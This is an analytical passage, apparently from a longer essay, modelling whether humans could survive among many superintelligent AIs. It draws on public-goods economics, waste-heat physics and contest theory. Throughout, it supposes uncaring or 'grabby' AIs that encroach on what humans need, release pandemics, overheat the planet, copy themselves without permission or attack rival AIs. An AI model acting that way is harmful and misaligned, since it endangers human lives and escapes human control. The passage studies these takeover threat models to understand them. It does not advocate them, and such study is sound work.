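The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humans would probably be safer among many superintelligent AIs than under one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if many coexist, about 10% of them will be aligned and humans will have advocates. They add that humanity may survive even when alignment is fairly unlikely, provided that a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

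This is a threshold claim, but they don't say how large the critical mass must be or what determines it. For provision, it depends on how many resources are needed and how much each caring AI is willing to give. Suppose again that saving everyone takes a billionth of all resources, and that 100 AIs hold equal shares. If each caring AI would give up one part in 10⁷ of its holdings, the critical mass is one. If each would give up one part in 10⁸, it is ten, and if each would give up only a billionth, all 100 must care. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's aligned AIs share humanity's values and would presumably give far more than one part in 10⁷, so outside a race, one of them should be enough.

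The threshold could be much higher if humans need something other than provision, such as a coalition strong enough to win a war. Having many AIs might then make things worse. Suppose that each AI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned:

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least a fifth are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | More than 99.99% | 0.2% |

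With a large population, the aligned share is almost certain to be close to a tenth. That is very good for humans if one aligned AI is enough, but disastrous if they need at least a fifth of the AIs to be aligned. In the second case, humans would have much better odds with a single AI than with a hundred.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because developers who train AIs on similar data with similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes. In the extreme case where either all the AIs turn out aligned or none do, a hundred of them give humans the same 10% chance as one.

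*What if there are lots of different AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It) mostly accepts the reasoning but rejects the 10% chance that an AI is good. If developers could make one AI in ten good, it says, humans might get a tenth of the universe by building many AIs and hoping that the good ones struck a deal for them. But it argues that developers who grow AIs through training, rather than designing them piece by piece, are nowhere near able to hit such a narrow target one time in ten. A thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different strange goals would include no advocate for humans. If each AI had a one in 10,000 chance of being good, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one good AI only about 1% of the time.

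That argument concerns an AI that wants happy, healthy and free people to flourish permanently. An AI that would at least keep some people alive should be more likely, though Greenblatt and Soares disagree about how much more likely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that humans could be provided for and still die as a "civilian casualty" of long and fruitless wars among AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, humans might do better to gamble once on a single AI, but they tentatively think that many AIs are still safer.

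### Leaving for a better AI

Humans might also survive among AIs that don't care about them, if each AI wants what humans produce and humans can leave one AI for another. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligent AI that gives human welfare no weight but wants the zinc that humans make. No government is strong enough to punish this AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and humans can move some of their zinc production there.

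In each period the local AI can buy the zinc, steal it or "skim", which means taking little enough that humans prefer to stay. It never buys, because skimming always pays more. If it ever steals, humans leave permanently with whatever production they can move. Write S for its gain from stealing in the first period, K for its gain from skimming in each period, and L for what it can still take in each period after humans have left. S is larger than K, and K is larger than L. The AI's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on a unit of income in the next period compared with a unit now. It skims if

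K / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δL / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − K) / (S − L)

If S is 10, K is 6 and L is 2, the AI must value next period's income at least half as much as today's (δ ≥ 0.5). The AI must be more patient when it is harder for humans to leave. If they can move less of their production, so that L is 5, the required δ rises to 0.8.

Thompson expects such AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. He also warns that making AIs short-sighted to reduce their power-seeking could lead them to take more from humans. But an industrial race could make even an immortal AI act impatiently. If it can double its resources in a year, a unit today is worth two units next year, so δ is 0.5 for a one-year period. That barely satisfies the first example and fails the second. If humans needed only a month to get away, the period would be a month and δ would be about 0.94, which satisfies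 both. Quick escape routes would therefore protect people partly by making theft less profitable.

The threat of leaving matters only if human output is worth something to the AI. Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. An AI might make zinc better than humans do, but it would still gain by leaving the zinc to them if its computing power could do more valuable work, such as designing nanomachines.

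This shows that human work might have some value, but not that it would be worth more than the land, food and energy that humans use. Binder gives a reason to doubt that it would. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says flatly that humans can't compete. If Carlsmith is right, S, K and L all shrink toward zero and the AI loses almost nothing when humans leave. It might then prefer to use their land for something else.

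Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through its other activities. He suggests that humans might bribe it to stop if they could define and enforce the agreement cheaply enough. But it is hard to see what humans could offer an AI that has no use for anything they own or make.

The model also omits some of the worst things an AI could do. Its version of theft leaves humans alive and free to leave, and an AI can't kill them to stop a rival from gaining their labour. Thompson acknowledges that leaving stops being an option if humans can't move, if the AIs collude or if one AI is far stronger than the rest.

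Humans would also have no reason to leave if every other AI would take just as much. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it wants less zinc, has an advantage in stealing or is more benevolent. A single caring AI with an open border could be that rival. If human output were valuable, other AIs might take less to keep people from leaving, which would also benefit those who never moved. If human output were worthless, the caring AI could still take people in, but the prospect of losing them would not lead other AIs to treat those who stayed any better.

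## Testing whether one uncaring AI can destroy what humans need

One AI can shelter humans without help from the others, but protecting the oceans from AI damage requires every AI to hold back. An uncaring AI will do so only if it has nothing to gain by encroaching on what humans need. Suppose for now that nobody can stop an AI from heating the planet or releasing a virus, whether through defence, punishment or binding agreement. Suppose also that there are no shelters, so people depend on the land, air and seas around them.

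### Restraint is harm with the sign reversed

Let hᵢ be the harm that AI i does to what humans need, with 0 for an AI that does none. If restraint simply means doing less harm, then AI i's contribution is gᵢ = −hᵢ, and the smallest contribution comes from the AI that does the most harm:

min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) = −max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

If four AIs do 0, 1, 2 and 7 units of harm, their restraint is 0, −1, −2 and −7. The smallest of these is −7, which corresponds to the largest harm, so the weakest-link rule for restraint is the same as the best-shot rule for harm. Under the best-shot rule a single success is enough, whether it is a battery hitting the warhead and saving the city or a warhead getting through and destroying it.

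Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the same symmetry in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They study situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and they treat situations in which any one member can spoil a joint effort as formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess did not weep, so he was not released.

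Restraint is harm with the sign reversed, so the rule for combining harms also determines the rule for combining restraint. If harms add up, so does restraint. If restraint were a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts, humans would suffer only the smallest of the harms, and a single AI that held back would save them. That would be true of a weapon that works only when every AI takes part in firing it, but not of industry, because nine AIs can ruin the air without the tenth.

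Calling restraint a weakest-link good therefore assumes that only the largest harm matters. Whether one AI is enough to kill everyone also depends on how much harm humans can survive. Call that amount H. If harms add up, humans survive as long as

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ H

Suppose H is 10 and each uncaring AI does 3 units of harm. Humans survive three of these AIs, which do 9 units in total, but not a fourth, which brings the total to 12. An AI that does 11 units would doom humans by itself, whether or not harms add up. So one uncaring AI dooms humans only if its own harm exceeds H, and the formulas don't determine whether it would.

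### Harms that one AI could do alone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares two imaginary technologies that differ in this way. The first is a nuclear bomb that anyone can make out of glass, metal and a battery. One person could destroy a city, but would struggle to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities. The danger to civilisation would come from the combined harm of hundreds of people each destroying at least one city. The second is a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Restraint is then a weakest-link good, because only one group has to succeed.

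Bostrom makes a similar distinction among actors with ordinary motives. In one of his scenarios, a state can devastate its rivals and gains by striking first. In another, global warming is several times worse than it really is, and a great many people each add slightly to it because they benefit from driving and farming. He notes that warming wouldn't be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars did.

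Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no one can reliably solve global problems, and actors have a wide range of motives. This is close to assuming that no actor can stop another. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. But he counts as devastation the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in this sense even if no single actor could kill everyone.

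The comparison with humans may also be too reassuring. Bostrom's example of the bomb depends on people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, and few people are like that. But an uncaring AI that can run without farms, breathable air or human customers might lose nothing in a disaster that kills every human, and a small gain would then be reason enough to cause one.

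Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research notes that if several AIs have some power and only some of them want rapid industrial expansion, the expansion will happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight it. He also thinks that a larger number of rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for example with a pandemic. The pandemic case fits the weakest-link rule well. One AI is also enough to start an industrial expansion, but whether the expansion kills anyone depends on how large it becomes.

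### How the risk grows with the number of AIs

Suppose that any one AI can do fatal harm, and that each has a probability q of holding back. If their choices are independent, the probability that all n of them hold back is

P = qⁿ

With q at 0.99, each AI is very likely to be safe, but a large group of them is not:

| Number of AIs | Probability that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
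| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

The probability that humans survive falls below one half at 69 AIs. For humans to have a 90% chance among 1,000 AIs, each AI's chance of failing could be at most about one in 9,500. Having many AIs helped humans when they needed only one provider, but here it makes at least one fatal encroacher very likely. Correlated motives would weaken both effects.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the same reasoning to the companies and governments that deploy AI. The more of them that can build powerful systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be overconfident, reckless or indifferent to the harm it might do. Those who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful AIs. But Carlsmith adds that the safety of different systems may be correlated, and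 that careful developers may have more resources. Similar arguments apply to many industries, including pharmaceuticals, where regulation and liability have helped to stop competition from eroding safety. It is therefore an empirical question how dangerous a large number of developers would be.

The formula also shows how risk accumulates over time. If each AI has a 0.99 probability of holding back from an attack for a decade, ten AIs have a 0.90 chance of getting through one decade without an attack, but only a 0.37 chance of getting through ten decades. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the concern that even if AIs obey their human owners, one owner will eventually order an AI to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. The essay compares this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with only nine nuclear-armed states. It concludes that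 humanity could probably survive with a handful of such AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to coordinate.

An AI that cares about humans can also fail to hold back by mistake. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects it to do more good than harm and goes ahead. They call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result.

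In their model, N agents all want the best for everyone, but each estimates the value of a project with some random error. If the project is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the same calculation as qⁿ, with q equal to 1 − p. In one example, the project's true value is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project beneficial. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. In a group of ten caring AIs, it could therefore be quite likely that one would do something that nearly all of them knew to be harmful.

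The agents can reduce this risk without talking to one another if they know roughly how many others could act. Each should ask whether the project would still look worthwhile if everyone else had judged it harmful. In a version of the model where projects are equally likely to be good or bad, an agent should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54 when there are two agents, or more than 1 when there are four. Caring AIs would have good reason to adopt such a rule, but an uncaring AI would not, because the danger it poses doesn't come from misjudging what is good for humans.

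### When harms add up

The argument so far assumes that one AI can do fatal harm, which is far from obvious when the harm comes from industrial by-products. Heat is a convenient test because every use of energy eventually produces it. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how much a growing civilisation's waste heat would warm its planet. They study technological species in general, so applying their work to competing AIs is only an illustration.

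A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much heat as it takes in, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Let T be the temperature without any waste heat, and let x be the waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight that the planet absorbs. The warming is then

ΔT = T × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates to space at an average temperature of about 255 K. Before any feedbacks, this gives:

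| Source of the waste heat | Total, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| One AI producing 2% | 2% | 1.3 K |
| Ten AIs producing 2% each | 20% | 12 K |
| One AI producing 20% | 20% | 12 K |

Balbi and Lingam use Earth's average surface temperature of 288 K instead, which raises the results to 1.4 K and 13 K. In either case, the planet warms by the same amount whether the heat comes from one AI or ten.

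They also collect estimates of how much warming life could withstand. A rapid rise of about 6 K might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 K, Earth might begin to lose its water. Four AIs producing 2% each would cause less than 6 K of warming, and five would cause more. It would take about ten to reach 12 K.

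Restraint on waste heat is therefore a summation good with a threshold, and an AI that encroaches only a little does no harm. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, less than 0.02% of absorbed sunlight. To warm the planet by 1.3 K, an AI would have to use 2%, more than a hundred times as much as all of humanity.

The amount of heating also depends on the energy source. Nuclear power or fuel adds nearly all of its energy to the planet as heat. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that already reaches Earth, so they warm the planet only because they reflect less light than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam estimate that this warming is at most about 30% of the power collected. Sunlight beamed down from space adds heat to Earth, but factories that stay in space do not.

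The formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out atmospheric changes that could add to the heat. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to expected waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, they got 0.36 K of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in a detailed climate simulation.

The example also shows that more AIs are more dangerous if each has the power to do serious harm, as with an engineered virus, but not if each simply has a smaller share of the world's factories. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 AIs are uncaring, so there are ten of them. If each produces 2%, the planet warms by 12 K. But if the same amount of industry as in the case of ten AIs is divided among all 1,000, each produces only 0.02%, and the ten uncaring ones warm the planet by about 0.1 K.

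An AI that starts with a thousandth of humanity's present energy use and doubles it every year without limit will release heat equal to 20% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 20 years. Starting a thousand times smaller would delay this by only ten years. Even with growth of 1% a year, Balbi and Lingam find that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

Nine AIs could keep their energy use constant for all that time without saving anyone if another AI kept growing. Its heat would eventually make up nearly all of the total, so the combined harm would be close to the harm from that AI alone. An uncaring AI might stop before then if the heat damaged its own machines, but machines can work at temperatures that would kill people. Waste heat therefore becomes a weakest-link case if at least one AI grows on Earth without limit, which some writers expect competition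 to cause.

### Does competition favour encroachers?

Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, makes the unusually hopeful assumptions that the first superintelligent AIs are somewhat kind, that defensive systems contain dangerous outbreaks, and that Earth starts out as a protected zone. He still guesses that most biological humans would be gone within 10 to 80 years, though he considers 80 very unrealistic. Some would die, while others might become uploads without clearly consenting.

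Arnold argues from how easy it is to copy and change digital minds. If no single coalition rules, he argues, at least some lineages of AIs will be "grabby", meaning that they spread and take resources as fast as they can. He writes, "It only takes one." The descendants of grabby AIs will tend to be grabby too, and the grabbiest will end up with the most resources. Humans may be safe while the solar system still has plenty of unused material. Once the AIs have used everything except Earth, sparing it means giving up the last unused material nearby.

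Arnold illustrates the pressure with *Factorio*, a video game in which the player builds factories on a planet with native creatures. He tried to avoid harming them, and when he found oil beneath one of their colonies, he spent a long time looking for another source. Later he built a mine near some of their camps. They attacked it repeatedly, and he could see how much easier everything would be without them. Arnold recognises that a game is weak evidence about AIs, so he adds historical cases, including the seizure of Native American land as the United States expanded. Both kinds of example suggest that mild concern for others can become harder to act on as untouched resources run out.

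In a comment that came up again in the discussion of Arnold's essay, Eli Tyre argued that selection among AIs is especially likely to eliminate small amounts of care for humans. AIs will differ in how much they care about humans and how cautious they are about the successors they build. Those that are best at seizing resources, and that build successors equally good at it, will multiply. After many generations, the AIs' values will be whatever helped their ancestors compete. In Tyre's view, slight care would save humans only if some early AIs had it and the AIs learned to coordinate before selection removed it.

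How fast selection would remove care depends on how much caring slows an AI's growth. Suppose that ten AIs start out equal. Nine care for humans and double in size every year, while the tenth spends nothing on humans and grows by a factor of 2.1. After 45 years, the tenth is as large as the other nine together. But if its yearly advantage were only one part in a million, catching up would take more than two million years. Yearly doubling couldn't last nearly that long, since only about 44 doublings separate humanity's present energy use from the entire output of the Sun.

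Tyre's argument is therefore strong if caring for humans slows an AI's growth by several per cent every year, and weak if it slows it by a millionth. A single loss also matters less than a repeated one. An AI that paused once to move its industry off Earth would fall behind, but no further after that.

Arnold says he is very uncertain about all this, and he offers his conclusion as a guess that deserves moderate confidence. He claims both that one grabby lineage is enough to destroy what humans need and that the other AIs will become more like it. If nobody can stop anybody, the first claim is the one that matters, because humans could die even if most AIs went on caring about them.

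### What it would take to avoid this

Greenblatt replied to Tyre that selection would not necessarily remove a small concern for humans. An AI with long-term goals can see that it needs power to achieve them, so it will compete for power as hard as an AI that wants only power. He made an exception for an extreme race without coordination, where rescuing humans might take more resources than an AI that cared only slightly would give up. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans.

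His reply explains how a caring AI could keep its values and stay competitive, but it does little to restrain uncaring AIs. It may even weaken restraint, because a caring AI that keeps up by copying its rivals' methods will add to the harm if those methods include heating the planet.

Selection also needs variation. Greenblatt noted in the same exchange that AIs should be able to keep their values stable much more easily than past societies did, because software can copy itself exactly. An AI could also, as Arnold suggests, change itself so that it no longer felt any pressure to take from weaker beings. But if nobody can stop anybody, humans would be safe only if every lineage able to do fatal harm did something like this, and an AI that is already grabby has no reason to.

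Someone might also choose which AIs multiply. *The selfish machine* points out that the usual conditions for natural selection require only that some variants reproduce more than others for non-random reasons. A breeder's preferences could be one such reason, and the essay compares selecting AIs to domesticating animals. Breeders who wanted gentle AIs could get them, just as people bred gentle dogs. This works only if the breeders control reproduction. If one AI copies itself without permission, the breeders no longer select among its descendants, which face the same competition as before.

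Early coordination is the most promising of these answers. Arnold thinks superintelligent AIs would probably see the danger and agree on a permanent safeguard, which he would count as a solution. Tyre would be moderately surprised if they never became able to do so. Both worry that coordination might come too late. Arnold estimates that a year's delay could give AIs hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time, enough for several generations to evolve. By then, the AIs that still cared about anything but growth might no longer be the strongest.

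The waste-heat example gives a rough deadline for an agreement among the AIs. An AI that starts at a thousandth of humanity's present energy use would warm Earth by 12 K after about 20 doublings. The AIs would have about 20 years to agree if energy use doubled every year, but less than five months if it doubled every week. An agreement limited to waste heat could at first leave out some small AIs, as long as total waste heat stayed low enough, but one about engineered viruses would have to include every AI able to make one.

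Whether the uncaring AIs join an agreement depends partly on what they want. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith says that an arms race, or a race to colonise space that burns up resources along the way, leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips could accept such a deal. It doesn't care about humans, but if sparing Earth means giving up only a billionth of what it will ever have, the caring AIs could easily offer it something worth more.

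The other problem is values that Carlsmith calls "locust-like". A locust-like AI wants growth and resource consumption as ends in themselves, so it gains nothing from a promise to stop wasting resources. He compares cooperating with one to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner. An AI could also develop such values over time. Carlsmith sees a general pressure toward valuing power for its own sake, because an AI that begins to do so may gain an advantage over those that want power only as a means.

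Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require others to keep locust-like AIs from arising or growing large enough to be a threat. That might mean banning the creation of certain kinds of AI and limiting reproduction, military power or expansion into space. He finds these measures frightening because whoever enforced them would need extraordinary foresight and control, and could use that control to impose tyranny or stagnation. The measures would also end any situation in which no one can stop anyone else, since an AI that wants only to grow will obey a limit only if others are strong enough to enforce it.

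## Testing whether caring AIs can stop uncaring ones

If no AI can stop another, a single uncaring AI dooms humans if it can do fatal harm alone and gains from it. But a caring AI might block an uncaring AI's mines before they reach the farms that feed people, or cure a virus before it spreads. The number of caring AIs humans need then depends on which side would win a contest between them.

### Provision and protection together

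Let C be the provision that keeps humans alive, as before. Let D be the protection that the caring AIs can supply, and let fⱼ be the force of uncaring AI j, measured in the same units as D. Humans survive if

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≥ C

and, for every uncaring AI j that would encroach,

D > fⱼ

This rule extrapolates from the economics of public goods and of conflict, and it isn't an established result in either.

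Humans need both provision and protection, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Suppose that C is 10, a caring AI has 14 units to spend, and an uncaring AI has a force of 6. The caring AI could either feed humans or defend them, but feeding them leaves only 4 units for defence, which is less than the uncaring AI's 6, so they die. A second caring AI with 4 units would save them if the two could combine forces. One caring AI may therefore be enough for provision but not for protection, and the "critical mass" of aligned AIs that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention depends partly on how strong the other AIs are.

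The number of uncaring AIs matters too, although it made no difference to provision. The rule compares D with one encroacher at a time, but if three uncaring AIs with a force of 6 each encroached at once, the caring AIs might need more than 18 units. The three wouldn't have to be allies, because their growing industries could reach the same farmland in the same year. An uncaring AI that had moved to Mercury and wanted nothing from Earth would not count.

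### Joint forces, single guardians and perimeters

The protection D also has to come from somewhere, and the rules for combining contributions apply to it as well. Suppose that three caring AIs can supply 2, 4 and 7 units of protection:

| How protection combines | D | Encroacher with force 1 | Force 5 | Force 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint force (sum) | 13 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| One guardian (largest) | 7 | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
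| Perimeter (smallest) | 2 | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Protection adds up when the AIs can send their forces to the same place under a shared plan. It is a best-shot good when only the strongest defence matters, as when several AIs look for a cure and everybody gets the best cure found. It is a weakest-link good when each AI guards its own stretch of a border and the encroacher can choose where to cross. AIs that don't trust one another enough to share a command might have to guard separate stretches, even if their combined force would be overwhelming.

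Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same three rules to computer security, where programmers and administrators each decide how much effort to put into a system they all use.

In Varian's model, agent i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works depends on F, which is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the efforts. Each agent tries to get the most from

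P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

If a system's reliability depends on the agents' total effort or on the largest single effort, the agent with the highest ratio of value to cost determines how reliable the system is, and the others free-ride. If reliability depends on the smallest effort, the agent with the lowest ratio determines it, because nobody gains by doing more than that agent does. Adding agents with differing costs therefore makes a system more reliable if it depends on total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the smallest effort.

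For example, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). An agent that decides alone then stops contributing when the system works with probability 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ. Suppose three caring AIs have value-to-cost ratios of 100, 20 and 5. They protect humans with probability 0.99 as a joint force, but with probability at most 0.80 along a perimeter. Adding an uncaring AI, whose ratio is zero, would leave the joint force at 0.99 but reduce the perimeter to 0.

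Varian also sketches an attack on the system. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender goes all out and the attacker makes a partial effort. The partial effort looks like a mistake, because the model assumes that each extra unit of defence helps less than the one before, which means that each extra unit of attack does more damage. An attacker should therefore attack with everything or not at all, and a defender who does just enough is safe only if the attacker has small reserves.

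Comparing the stakes is still useful, because an AI that cares only slightly about humans might seem unlikely to protect them well, but an uncaring AI may also gain little by encroaching on them. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take about a billionth of all resources, so by that estimate an encroacher would gain only about that much by not sparing them. Outside a race, neither side would have much reason to fight hard.

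### Fifty sites or five refuges

An invented example shows how far the outcome depends on what counts as survival. Suppose that caring AIs guard fifty sites, and that losing any one of them would kill everyone. They might be laboratories that each hold a lethal virus. Each site holds with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all fifty hold is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To raise this to 0.99, the guardians would have to make each site hold with a probability of about 0.9998.

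Now suppose that the AIs guard five refuges, and that any one of them could keep humanity going. The guards are much worse, so each refuge holds with a probability of only 0.6. The probability that at least one holds is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Humans are far safer behind the bad guards than behind the good ones. If the goal is for some humans to live somewhere, protection is a best-shot good and extra refuges help. If the goal is for Earth to stay habitable, many things have to hold at once, and every extra site adds another way to fail. If the goal is for most people now alive to survive, the answer may lie in between. If people lived in fifty self-sufficient habitats of equal size, each with a 0.99 chance of holding, 99% of the people would survive on average, since losing one habitat would not kill those in the others.

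Both calculations assume that sites fail independently. If all five refuges ran the same software, and there was a 10% chance that one attack would open all of them, the chance that at least one held would fall to about 0.89. If the fifty sites could only hold or fail together, however, the chance that all of them held would rise to 0.99.

### When the attacker chooses the front

The example also assumes that each site has a fixed chance of holding, but an attacker can decide where to attack and how much to spend. Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) analyses a contest in which a defender must hold every front and an attacker needs to win only one. Multiple fronts put the defender at a considerable disadvantage. If there are enough fronts, the defender gains nothing on average, even with an advantage at each front. Sometimes the defender does best to surrender without spending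 anything.

On each front, if the attacker spends a and the defender spends d, the defender wins with probability

d / (a + d)

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, proved that this contest has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing). With n fronts, the defender always fights if holding all of them is worth at least n − 1 times as much to it as winning one is to the attacker. Otherwise it fights only some of the time. They worked out the spending for four fronts, and the chance of holding all four follows from their numbers:

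| | Attacker's prize is 40 | Attacker's prize is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's prize | 200 | 200 |
| How often the defender fights | Always | 83% of the time |
| Defender's spending per front, when it fights | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Attacker's spending per front | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Chance that all four fronts hold | 48% | 26% |

In the first case, the defender outspends the attacker five to one on every front and still loses more than half the time. A defender with fifty sites would always fight only if it valued holding all of them at least 49 times as much as the attacker valued taking one. If it valued them five times as much, it would fight about 10% of the time and hold every site only about 4% of the time.

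The combined rule assumes a different kind of contest, in which the stronger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, analysed this kind of contest, including the case where the defender needs to keep only one target. If the defender must hold all n targets, it can expect to gain from defending them only if its prize is more than n times the attacker's. If it needs only one of n, its prize can be as small as just over 1/n of the attacker's. A guardian of fifty essential sites would therefore need more than fifty times as much at stake as the attacker, while a guardian of five interchangeable refuges would need just over a fifth as much. An AI that cares slightly about humans might defend the refuges and abandon the sites.

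Chowdhury et al. (2015) found a similar asymmetry between groups. When the attackers need only one success and every defender must hold, only one attacker is active in any equilibrium, while all the defenders are active and make equal effort. The active attacker need not be the one with the most to gain. Among AIs, a single uncaring system might do damage that benefits several others, while every caring AI responsible for part of the defence would have to put effort into it.

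### Attack time, defence time and lag

AIs may also arrive at different times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that wants to disable every possible rival before any of them can stop it. A second AI appears after a lag and tries to build a defence. If the attack takes time A to prepare, the defence takes time B, and the lag is L, the first AI prevails when

A < L + B

The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become powerful, so that time doesn't affect which one wins. The defender has to prepare faster than the attacker by more than the lag. If the defence takes longer to prepare than the attack, the attacker wins even with no lag.

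Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as bell curves. In one case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 (they give no units, so days are only an illustration). On average, the second AI's defence is ready on day 18, which is 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of that gap is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the first AI has about a 0.3% chance of striking before the defence is ready. If the lag averaged 30 days, that chance would rise to about 75%.

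If the first AI is uncaring and wins, no AI is left that might protect humans. If it loses, humans may still be in danger, because defending them may take longer than defending an AI. An AI could perhaps protect itself with hidden copies, but humans need shelters, medicines and clean air. In the same case, suppose the second AI needed 33 days to protect humans as well as itself. It would finish on day 48, but the attack would come on day 30, so humans might not survive even though the AI would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think their model suits conflicts between AIs better than conflicts between AIs and humans, which would be more like conventional war.

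In the model, a complete victory becomes less likely as the number of AIs grows, because the attacker must satisfy the condition against every rival. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first also has more reason to defend than to attack. Both effects are good for the AIs, but an uncaring AI could kill humans without defeating every AI that cares about them.

The model leaves out differences between the AIs, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligning an AI might make it slightly less capable than its rivals. Caring AIs would then have longer attack and defence times, in addition to any lag.

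### Does more investment favour the defender?

Attack and defence times depend on how much each side invests, and AIs could invest far more than people do. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In its models of ground invasions and software attacks, larger investments help the attacker at first and the defender later. A defending army too small to cover its border leaves gaps, and the attacker can concentrate on one of them, but these gaps close once both armies are large enough.

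For software, suppose that a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D of them, at random and independently. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) / N

The table below shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column is an addition to their model, and it matters if a single flaw is enough to kill everyone.

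| Flaws that each side finds | Expected number known only to the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender has not fixed starts to fall after each side has found half of them. But when each side has found nine flaws out of ten, the attacker is still 90% likely to know the one the defender missed. If one breach is fatal, extra investment helps the defender little until it has found nearly every flaw.

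Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised search tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. New code also brings new flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than they appear.

Some kinds of conflict may never reach the stage at which investment favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missile defence. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, about one gets through, and if both sides fire a hundred times as many, about 100 do. The defender could change this only by filling the sky with interceptors so densely that no path remained open, but the interceptors would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might be able to close every path, because drones can hover and coordinate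 their movements.

A caring AI would therefore do best to protect people where it can guard every way in, and a sealed refuge has fewer ways in than a planet.

### Evidence from cyber security and biology

Recent assessments concern people who use AI to attack or defend, not AIs that fight one another. They are still the closest evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain an advantage as AI improves.

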